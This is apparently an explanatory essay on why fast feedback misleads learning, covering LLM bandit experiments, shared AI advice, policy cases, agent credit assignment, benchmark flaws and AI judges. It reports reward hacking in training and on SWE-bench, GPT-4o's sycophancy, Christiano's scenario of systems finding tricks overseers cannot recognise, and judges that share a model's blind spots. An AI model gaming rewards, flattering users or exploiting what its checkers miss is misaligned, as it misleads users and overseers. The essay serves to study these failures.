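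The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular types of job, on a scale from 0 (every group is spread evenly) to 2 (each group does only one type of work). Random hiring scored 0.25 and people playing the same game scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The patterns usually differed from one run to the next, so the models were mostly forming new biases during the game instead of applying old ones.

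A model that never hired a Weki as a doctor would still average 36 successes in 40 rounds, as it would with any other strategy, so fast and accurate feedback did not show that anything was wrong. It is less clear whether this is the hot stove effect. Tech Brew describes a model that was told one of its doctors had failed, then avoided hiring that person's group as doctors and made them janitors instead. But 90 per cent of first results were successes, so much of the sorting probably came from repeating what had worked.

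*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found that models kept making the same choice even after failures. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose 100 times between two planets, each of which yielded gold on a quarter of visits. At the setting with the least randomness, the model chose the same planet at least 80 times in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. The models switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of failures. They avoided the other planet because they had gathered too little evidence about it, not because of a bad result there, as the hot stove effect would require.

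This habit can leave a model with the worse option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to pass arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. They reminded the models in the prompt that an assistant with few attempts might deserve another look. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all tended to settle on one assistant within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. When the researchers lowered the worse assistant's success rate to 40 per cent, the Qwen model still came to rely on it in half the runs. That share fell to zero when a calculator supplied scores that favoured less-tried options.

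However, *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored substantially more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones. A failure in the planet game earned no reward, which may not have been bad enough to make the models try other options. More exploration could lead a model to abandon an option sooner, but also to return to it sooner.

All of these experiments used games in which the model saw a running record of results. They show that models often settle too early, but it is still an inference that any deployed adviser has wrongly avoided a supplier or a treatment after an early bad result.

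### Advice that many people follow

Suppose a purchasing assistant advises 1,000 firms, and one supplier has a true average of +0.5 on the scale used earlier. If each firm tries the supplier once and judges for itself, about 310 will drop it. If the assistant instead rates the supplier from a single early result and every firm follows the rating, there is a 69 per cent chance that all 1,000 buy and a 31 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of firms avoiding the supplier is about 310 either way. But if every firm avoids the supplier, there are no new deliveries to show that the rating was wrong.

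The opposite mistake, recommending a bad supplier, would be short-lived because up to 1,000 firms would soon be complaining to the assistant's developer about late deliveries. The developer gets no such complaints when the assistant wrongly avoids a good supplier, because the firms have never used it.

A treatment that an AI adviser ranks too low would be in a similar position, as would good applicants whom a hiring screener rejects.

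One objection is that somebody will still try the option. Denrell's *Hot Stove Effect* notes that friends and bosses often get people to do things they would have avoided. People don't always follow AI advice either. In a laboratory study of hiring described by the University of Washington (2025), participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. If 100 of the 1,000 firms ignored the assistant and bought from the supplier, their average result would be accurate to within about 0.1, easily enough to show that a supplier with a true average of +0.5 was worth using.

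But this works only if someone pools the 100 results. If each firm sees only its own delivery, about 31 will have had a bad one and will probably drop the supplier too. The remaining users may also be unusual. Doctors who override advice against a treatment may do so mainly for patients for whom everything else has failed, which would make a good treatment look poor. Friends and bosses are also less likely to suggest the avoided option if they consult the same assistant.

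The supplier can offer a free trial, and a drug's manufacturer can pay for a clinical trial. A rejected job applicant has fewer ways to produce new evidence, so a second employer's independent judgement matters more. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications to employers using an AI screening tool. eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that the 156 employers shared 42 models. According to Stanford HAI, applicants were more likely to be rejected for every job they applied for than if each decision had been independent. In the largest earlier study of hiring outcomes, assuming independence had accurately predicted how often applicants were rejected for every job.

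The data predate ChatGPT, and the comparison counts rejections without showing which rejected applicants would have done well. It still suggests that applicants can't rely on getting a fresh chance from the next employer if it uses the same vendor. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested language models from ten providers on multiple-choice hiring questions and found that their biases were correlated, so an applicant whom one provider's model wrongly rejects may do no better with another's.

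## When many decisions lie behind one outcome

A government learns much less about any one of its policies from a year of slow growth than a buyer can learn about a supplier from one late delivery, because taxes, interest rates, public spending, foreign demand and luck all affect growth. Even accurate, public and prompt growth figures don't solve this credit assignment problem.

### Superstitious learning

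Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that superstitious learning, or confidently crediting the wrong action, is common when times are very good or very bad. In very good times only an exceptionally bad practice leads to failure, and in very bad times no practice leads to success.

Suppose a firm counts growth above 2 per cent as a success. A good pricing policy adds 1 percentage point to its growth, and a bad one subtracts 1. If a boom would otherwise have given the firm 6 per cent growth, it grows by 7 or 5 per cent and succeeds with either policy. If a slump would otherwise have shrunk it by 4 per cent, it fails with either. The policy determines whether the firm succeeds only if growth would otherwise have been between 1 and 3 per cent.

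A firm that always succeeds therefore becomes attached to whatever practices it started with, while one that always fails keeps dropping practices, including good ones. If a firm adopts an AI adviser during a boom, the adviser will probably get credit for the boom. Levitt and March add that people who favour a policy often take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, so even a bad result may not change their minds.

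*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes putting hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed clear rituals. One turned anticlockwise between feeds, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird repeated whatever it had happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived. After he stopped the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it gave up.

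Skinner also reported that food every 15 seconds produced rituals much more effectively than food every minute, partly because the bird had less time to do other things between feedings. If he was right, faster feedback strengthened the false lesson.

Later experiments cast doubt on Skinner's explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with six pigeons and recorded what each bird did throughout the time between feeds. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes one bird that at first spent over 90 per cent of the last two seconds before each feed with its head in the feeder. If Skinner was right, the food should have strengthened that habit. After seven sessions, though, the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall, and it mostly pecked for the next 29 sessions. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pigeons turn to food-related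 behaviour when food is likely and to other activities when it isn't. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The basis of superstitious behavior*, also found that the birds directed most of their activity at the wall with the feeder.

The pigeons are therefore doubtful evidence that coincidence alone creates habits. Levitt and March's argument doesn't depend on them, because a firm that would have succeeded with any policy can't learn from its success which policy was best.

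### Twenty decisions and one outcome

Suppose 20 independent decisions contribute equally to an outcome and nothing else affects it. Each explains 1/20, or 5 per cent, of the variance, so its correlation with the outcome is *r* = √0.05, or about 0.22. An analyst who has records of only one of the decisions needs roughly

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]² + 3 = 155

independent outcomes to detect its effect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the analyst an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, converts the correlation to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal.

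A government may have only a few dozen comparable cases. With 36, the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 26 per cent. The measured correlation would have to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a government that found the effect would overestimate the correlation by roughly half or more. If it tested all 20 decisions and none mattered, it would still have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

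Better records reduce the number of outcomes an analyst needs. If the analyst knew all 20 decisions and nothing else affected the outcome, about 20 varied cases would be enough to calculate each decision's effect exactly. But wars, harvests and foreign recessions also affect growth. If the 20 decisions together explained only half the variance, an analyst with records of only one decision would need about 312 outcomes.

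The speed of feedback matters because it limits how many outcomes people can collect. A busy website might get 155 outcomes in an hour. A government that judges its policies by annual growth would need 155 years, by which time the economy would have changed greatly. Collecting that many quarterly figures would still take 39 years, and neighbouring quarters are not independent. The government could also use data from other countries, but countries often share the same recessions.

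### When one model advises on every decision

The calculation assumes that the 20 decisions vary independently. If 20 officials consult the same model, they may all expand their programmes when it is optimistic about the economy and cut them when it isn't. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two of their decisions. Even with complete records, separating one decision's effect from the other 19 then takes about

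1 / (1 − *ρ*)

times as many outcomes as it would if the decisions were independent. That is about twice as many when *ρ* is 0.5 and ten times as many when it is 0.9. If the decisions always move together, no number of outcomes is enough.

Shared advice can also make a harmful decision look good. Suppose that when the model recommends expansion, 19 of the 20 decisions each add 0.1 points to growth and the other subtracts 0.1. The total is +1.8 points, so officials see good growth every time they make the harmful decision. If the decisions had varied independently, growth would have been lower on average when officials made the harmful one, and with enough cases they could have noticed.

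The combined effect of the 20 decisions becomes easier to see because their individual effects no longer partly cancel out. A government might therefore find out fairly soon whether the model's general approach works, but never learn which part of it is wrong. Even judging the general approach requires a comparison with times or places where officials did something else, and there are fewer of those if other governments use the same model.

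In 1988, Levitt and March worried that the expert systems of the time would make organisations apply their rules more reliably, and that this would make learning harder by removing accidental experiments. A clerk who misremembers a rule, for example, runs such an experiment by handling a case differently.

### A policy case: bail in Kentucky

Albright's study of bail judges in Kentucky shows how hard it is to trace the effect of a recommendation even on the human decision. The judges' risk information came from a checklist, not a modern AI model. The checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A court officer phoned the judge to describe the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within a few minutes. The checklist stayed the same, but in June 2011 a new law required discussion of the risk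 level and recommended that low-risk and moderate-risk defendants not have to post money to leave jail.

About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had previously set lenient terms in only 32 per cent. If recommendations only inform people, judges who already knew the risk level should have carried on as before, because the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant.

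Albright analysed about 131,000 cases, comparing the change in decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Lenient decisions in the first group rose by about 50 per cent. Part of this rise could have come from judges who had not previously used the risk levels. She estimated that judges had used them in about 80 per cent of cases before the law, and adjusted for the remaining cases to reach the figure of 30 to 40 per cent for borderline cases.

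If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point out that it came from the legislature. The results fit Albright's view that judges therefore worry less about blame, but they don't measure that worry. Some judges may instead have deferred to the law, and advice from an AI company would not have that authority. Convenience probably explains little, since a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

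Shifting responsibility in this way makes credit assignment harder. If people follow a recommendation because it protects them, the recommendation and the decision differ less often, and an analyst needs cases where they differ to separate their effects. The judge may also have less reason to investigate a bad result if the blame falls on the legislature.

The last step, from the judge's decision to crime or missed court dates, is harder still to trace. The law was about 150 pages long and also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so judges saw a different mix of defendants afterwards. Albright left those offences out of her analysis, but comparing the state's total crime before and after the law would combine the effects of the recommendations, the policing changes and everything else that happened that year.

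Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their paper on prediction tools in social systems. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 per cent after the state adopted a risk assessment in 2017. But they warn that states often introduce these tools alongside other reforms, so it is hard to know how much of such a fall the tool caused.

### A company case: buying a bank

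Suppose an AI system advises a bank to buy a smaller competitor and move its customers onto the bank's computer system within six months. The bank's executives agree to the purchase but take a year to move the customers, close more branches than the system suggested and keep the competitor's managers. Two years later, the bank's profits are up 4 per cent. Interest rates have also risen, which has raised profits at most banks.

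The bank can look up what the system recommended, but it is less clear whether the advice changed the decision, because the executives may have wanted the purchase anyway. They could have settled this by writing down their own choice before they saw the recommendation. To find out whether the purchase raised profits, the bank would have to estimate what both banks would have earned separately. Even a good estimate would not show whether the slower move helped, because the bank made only one purchase and did all these things together.

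Executives may still conclude that they are good at mergers. Zollo found some evidence of this in a sample of US bank mergers that did not involve AI. When managers rated their previous acquisitions more highly, their next one tended to perform worse, and this relationship was stronger among managers with more experience. He suggests that their confidence had grown faster than their competence.

Zollo acknowledges other explanations for the basic relationship. An unusually successful merger is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, and managers may try harder after a failure. He therefore gives more weight to the finding that the relationship strengthens with experience. The relationship was weaker when managers had more varied experience and when they had systematically written down what they learned. The later journal version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*,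 argues that the problem is particularly relevant to rare decisions such as mergers, partly because their success is hard to judge objectively.

### A new model version as a natural experiment

A change of model version can help because it changes the advice on a known date, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the customer. Economists call a change like this a natural experiment. Suppose a new version of a maintenance assistant tells factories to replace pumps after three years instead of five, but gives the same advice about motors as before. Pump failures fall from 12 to 8 per 100 machines, while motor failures fall from 10 to 9. The estimated effect is

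(8 − 12) − (9 − 10) = −3

or three fewer failures per 100 pumps. The motors allow for whatever else changed at the factories, such as milder weather, provided it would have affected pumps and motors equally. Albright's comparison of risk groups works in the same way.

AI systems have an advantage over human advisers in such studies. If the old version is still available, the firm can run both versions on its stored cases and see where their recommendations differ. It could not ask a retired engineer to advise on thousands of old cases as if the past two years had not happened.

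The experiment fails if something else that affects pumps changes at the same time. The factory might retrain its pump engineers when it installs the new version, or managers might start consulting the assistant about their worst pumps. The change in Kentucky's arrests could have spoiled Albright's study in a similar way. She also cites a study of US immigration officials, whose release rate fell by 50 per cent after release recommendations disappeared from their system. The system's risk predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

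A retrained model often differs from the old one in many ways. If it changes its advice on all 20 of a government's decisions, comparing outcomes under the two models shows the combined effect of the changes but not the effect of each one. If results take two years to arrive and the developer releases a new version every six months, each outcome may also reflect advice from several versions. Having many customers doesn't help much if they all switch on the same day and a recession starts the next, because no group is still using the old version for comparison. Randomised rollouts avoid this by giving the new version to some randomly chosen customers before others.

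### Agents whose tasks can be rerun

Developers face the same problem when they train agents, AI systems that take many steps to complete a task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agent tasks typically take between 10 and more than 100 turns. In one set-up with software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns. Relative scoring gives a wrong command at turn 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps that followed it. Zhang describes experiments in which agents trained this way fell into repeating the same safe actions.

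If the developer can rerun the task, there is a direct solution. They restore everything to how it was just before turn 3, try a different command and let the agent finish. The credit for the original command is

(success rate with the original command) − (success rate with the alternative)

If 20 of 100 runs succeed with the original command and 60 of 100 with the alternative, the original command's credit is −40 percentage points. Zhang shows that this comparison is correct on average if both sets of runs start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. But testing one alternative this way at each of 64 turns would take 12,800 runs. Reruns may also differ for other reasons, such as a changed web page, so Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to see how much the results vary.

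Many recent methods try to get similar information from fewer runs. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes two, GiGPO and HGPO, that find moments when separate attempts reached the same state and compare what the agent did next. *Self-Credit* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same question. *TRCA* (2026) also starts several attempts from the same conditions, but scores each step against a rubric. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and needs no runs beyond those used in training. Its tests used a simulated household and a simulated online shop, which researchers can restart as often as they like.

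Other methods have a language model read the record of a finished attempt and judge which steps mattered, or guess what would have happened otherwise. These methods can be useful for training, but Zhang treats their scores as predictions unless someone has checked them against real reruns or other good evidence about cause and effect. Chai and colleagues, who graded each stage of their forecasting agent's research, prove that such grades can give the same average update as the final outcome with less noise. The proof assumes the grades correctly reflect how each stage affects the expected outcome, which is hard to confirm without outcomes.

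Zhang also proves that without reruns or further assumptions, a record of actions and outcomes may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or did harm. For example, suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it has frozen, and only then, and the task always succeeds. The record includes the restarts but not whether the server had frozen. Perhaps a frozen server has to be restarted, and restarting a healthy one does no harm. Or perhaps a frozen server would have recovered by itself, and restarting a healthy one would have ruined the task. The record would be the same in both cases, but restarting every time would be safe only in the first.

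Records of economic policy can have the same gap if ministers cut taxes when they privately expect a slump. The agent's developer can restart a healthy server and see what happens, but the ministers can't rerun the year without the tax cut.

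## Quick signals that measure the wrong thing

A developer who can rerun an agent's task a hundred times still has to decide what counts as success. If the developer counts a repair as successful whenever the tests pass, the reruns will show which commands make the tests pass, but not whether the software works. Fast feedback corrects only the errors that the chosen measure detects, and it can create new ones when that measure differs from the real goal.

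*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates the problem with a captive dolphin in Mississippi. Its handler gave it fish for bringing in litter, so it hid litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. The feedback was immediate and accurate, but the number of pieces was a poor measure of how clean the pool was. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the problems that come from giving a system the wrong objective.

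### Why more optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For nearly all answers, the score equals the true quality, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and scores 10, although its true quality is −5.

| Answers tried | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
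|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

With 1,000 answers, the developer would do better to pick one at random. But the developer sees only the scores, which keep improving. Faster scoring makes the problem worse, because it lets the developer try more answers.

A proxy with ordinary random errors does less damage. If the score were the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, the highest-scoring of ten answers would have an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, those averages would be 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality roughly doubles, but so does the quality of the selected answer.

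Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. But trial and error can't show whether someone has given Bob good help in deciding if Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes both tasks easier, but Christiano expects it to help far more with persuasion, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for achieving whatever people can measure quickly.

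He thinks proxies that work today would then stop tracking their goals. A police force that aims to reduce complaints might start by preventing crime but end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. This forecast is based on reasoning about incentives, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether people can keep noticing and fixing bad proxies.

### Coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a bug or request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model sees the description and the code but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them. Three engineers had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024.

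OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, a correct program failed unless it named a function "get_annotation". Other tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests checked all three that the original programmer had fixed at once.

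The flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies the 59.4 per cent figure to the whole benchmark. It also notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to criticise a test on which rivals did well.

A model can pass a flawed test if its training data included the hidden details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a setting called "edit_only", which the tests required but the description did not mention. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly depended on what models had seen in training.

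Because OpenAI reviewed only problems that a model often failed, it could learn little about tests that pass bad code. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the flaw engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

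The tests checked each program quickly, but OpenAI took 18 months to report how flawed the first set was. During that time, developers compared models using scores that partly measured the wrong thing.

An incomplete repair that passes may just be a mistake. Stronger evidence of reward hacking is a reward that rises during training while the model's real performance falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the same book, search agents made excessive tool calls when the reward ignored how they behaved, and they exploited a more complicated reward with several parts. Verma's remedy was to make the reward depend on getting the right answer. Verma trained fairly small models on one or a few processors, so these cases show how the failure happens, but not how common it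 is in the largest current models.

Outside training, the measure a firm chooses can greatly change how useful a coding assistant appears. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

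A firm that judged the tools by commits would therefore see a gain six times as large as one that judged them by releases. Demirer and colleagues think people have become the bottleneck, because they still have to review the code and prepare each release, so the gap doesn't mean the extra code was bad. They also found more new apps in app stores, but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

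### User approval and GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of the update's changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

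Automated tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, partly from user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

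This quick correction in work without an answer key counts against the simplest form of the claim. People could recognise the flattery by reading a single conversation, and OpenAI still had the previous version available. Neither advantage would have helped much with a subtler bias that every earlier version shared.

Milder sycophancy remained common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit told them to take it home. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up and blamed the park.

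In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or try to repair it. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. A developer who trained a model on participants' approval would therefore reward the behaviour that had harmed their judgement.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a reward aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to a system card cited by *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). Whether newer models have improved depends on the test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several recent models almost never gave in to simple pressure, such as a user insisting on a false claim. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten stories by people who had behaved badly, it accepted the writer's misleading framing half the time. Ten stories are too few for a reliable rate, but the results together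 suggest that developers have fixed the forms of sycophancy that are easiest to test for.

Anthropic's own audit found a small improvement between two of its models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 and Opus 5 scored 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which tested models from many companies, found no significant trend since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more reasons for their position than against it.

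The September tests in *FIGS* (2026) show that correcting sycophancy can cause the opposite error. Eight current models were often sycophantic with their usual instructions, and all eight became less so when the researchers told them to put accuracy first. But they also became more likely to respond coldly or paternalistically to people who deserved support. The failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have recorded an improvement in every model.

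### Health costs in place of health needs

In an older case, US hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra care to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for how sick they were, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Insurers had a bill for every treatment they paid for, so they could check the predictions against complete and objective records.

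*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Scores based on predicted costs therefore understated Black patients' needs. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of treatment, but one receives all of it and the other only 80 per cent. A perfect forecast of costs gives them scores of $10,000 and $8,000. The second person would have to need $12,500 of treatment, 25 per cent more than the first, to get the same score.

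At the score that automatically marked patients for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by health rather than forecast cost would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. More billing data would have made the cost forecasts more accurate without reducing this bias. Obermeyer's team found the bias because they also had medical records, which measured health separately from cost.

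The researchers told the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84 per cent. That figure came from reanalysing records, so it doesn't show how much patients' health would have improved. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, and demanded that it deal with the problem.

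### Questions of value

Medical records could expose the problem with using costs as a measure because people broadly agree that a programme for sick patients should select sick patients. Some questions have no such second measure. Suppose a user asks a model whether it would be right to stop speaking to their brother. The model says yes, and the user gives a thumbs-up. If the two never speak again, that doesn't show whether the advice was right, since people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what the user owed their brother.

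Approval is often the only quick signal on such questions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could catch advice that people come to regret, but it would miss advice that left someone content and unfair to others. Christiano also lists reported life satisfaction among the measures that could diverge from whether people are actually living good lives.

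Some philosophers would say that careful thought provides its own feedback. John Rawls described people adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A developer can run a simple version of this check in seconds, without waiting for an outcome. If a model answers that blocking a road is acceptable for a left-wing cause but not for a right-wing one, and can't give a relevant difference, at least one answer needs to change.

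The objection is that judgements can be consistent and still all be wrong. A model that gives no weight to animal suffering could apply that view without a single contradiction. The notation used earlier for bias shows why. If the right answers to two questions are *v*₁ and *v*₂ and both judgements share the same lean *b*, comparing them gives

(*v*₁ + *b*) − (*v*₂ + *b*) = *v*₁ − *v*₂

The lean cancels out, so the comparison can't reveal it. The notation assumes that value questions have right answers, which some philosophers deny. The difficulty would remain even if they read *v* as what a person would conclude after full reflection.

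Argument can do more than check consistency when it brings in outside evidence. Opponents of slavery pointed out contradictions in its defenders' talk of liberty, but they also published the testimony of people who had been enslaved. This helped expose a mistake that many people shared, without anyone having to wait for a forecast to resolve. Shared mistakes would be harder to expose this way if people on both sides of an argument relied on the same model for their facts and objections.

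A developer can easily measure whether an argument changed someone's mind, and could train a model to produce arguments that do. But bad arguments can also change minds, so the model might become very persuasive without helping anyone see what they had got wrong.

### When a bad signal can be repaired

One reply is that people can fix a fast signal quickly once they see it is wrong. A commenter on Christiano's post imagines an AI system that has to reduce reported crime and does so by making the report forms longer. People would soon notice and forbid the longer forms. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a method nobody noticed, and by then they would know a good deal about how such systems fail.

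Christiano agrees that such repairs would work for a while, but he worries that the system keeps searching for new tricks after each one. Suppose there are 100 ways to lower reported crime without lowering crime, and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Once they have banned those 90, any trick the system finds will be one they can't recognise. The repairs still help if preventing crime is now easier than finding one of the remaining ten, but a more capable system may find them anyway.

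The reply is strongest when someone can independently check whether the goal is being met, as Obermeyer's team did with medical records and ChatGPT's users did by reading its answers. The person who finds the problem must also be able to get it fixed, and someone must check the new signal for the opposite error, as *FIGS* shows. On questions of value, people may disagree about whether anything needs fixing.

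In the discussion under the post, Carl Shulman argued that people would use fairly trustworthy AI systems to build better ones and undo much of the earlier damage. Christiano also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The SWE-bench Pro audit gives Shulman's argument some support, since OpenAI used AI agents to find flaws that had previously been too expensive to look for on that scale. But the process that relied on those agents identified tests that checked too little, and so let incomplete repairs pass, as the main flaw in only 4.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 9.4 per cent for the engineers.

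## When AI systems assess the outcomes of AI decisions

AI systems can audit tests, as OpenAI's agents did for SWE-bench Pro, and they now also assess a good deal of other AI systems' work. Developers use language models to mark answers in training. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes software agents that use a model to rank possible repairs before anyone runs them, and to decide whether to accept a change or ask a person to review it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) mentions similar uses in hiring, teaching, customer service and social media moderation. A call centre could also use a model to rate its staff from recordings, and a government department could use one to summarise complaints or evaluate a job-training programme.

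AI models used to assess outcomes, which researchers call judges, are fast and cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several judges on 5,003 marking decisions about essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. GPT-5.6 Luna took 14 minutes and cost less than $2. Jev, a model that only chooses between fixed answers, took 29 seconds and cost 6 cents. Assessment this fast and cheap can greatly shorten the wait for a verdict. But correcting an error also requires an independent verdict, and a judge may share the errors of the system it assesses.

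### A lower error rate from the same decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. An independent assessor that catches 90 per cent of errors will report 90. The firm then replaces the assessor with a model that shares the system's blind spot, which caused 60 of the errors. The new assessor misses those 60 and catches 90 per cent of the other 40, so it reports 36. This example assumes that neither assessor flags any correct decisions.

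| | Independent assessor | Assessor with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 36 |
| Measured error rate | 9% | 3.6% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 64 |
| Share of approved decisions that are wrong | 1.1% | 6.6% |

The measured error rate falls from 9 to 3.6 per cent, although the decisions are the same. A manager who didn't know that the assessor had changed might think the system had improved. If the firm corrected the 36 errors and ran the new assessor again, the measured rate would be close to zero, even though 64 errors would remain.

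The blind spot can also lead the firm to choose the worse of two systems. Suppose a rival system makes only 60 errors, none of them caused by this blind spot. The new assessor catches 54 of them and reports an error rate of 5.4 per cent, so the rival looks worse than the system that made 100 errors.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two models that err independently can still agree often. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions. Anyone measuring shared errors has to allow for this agreement.

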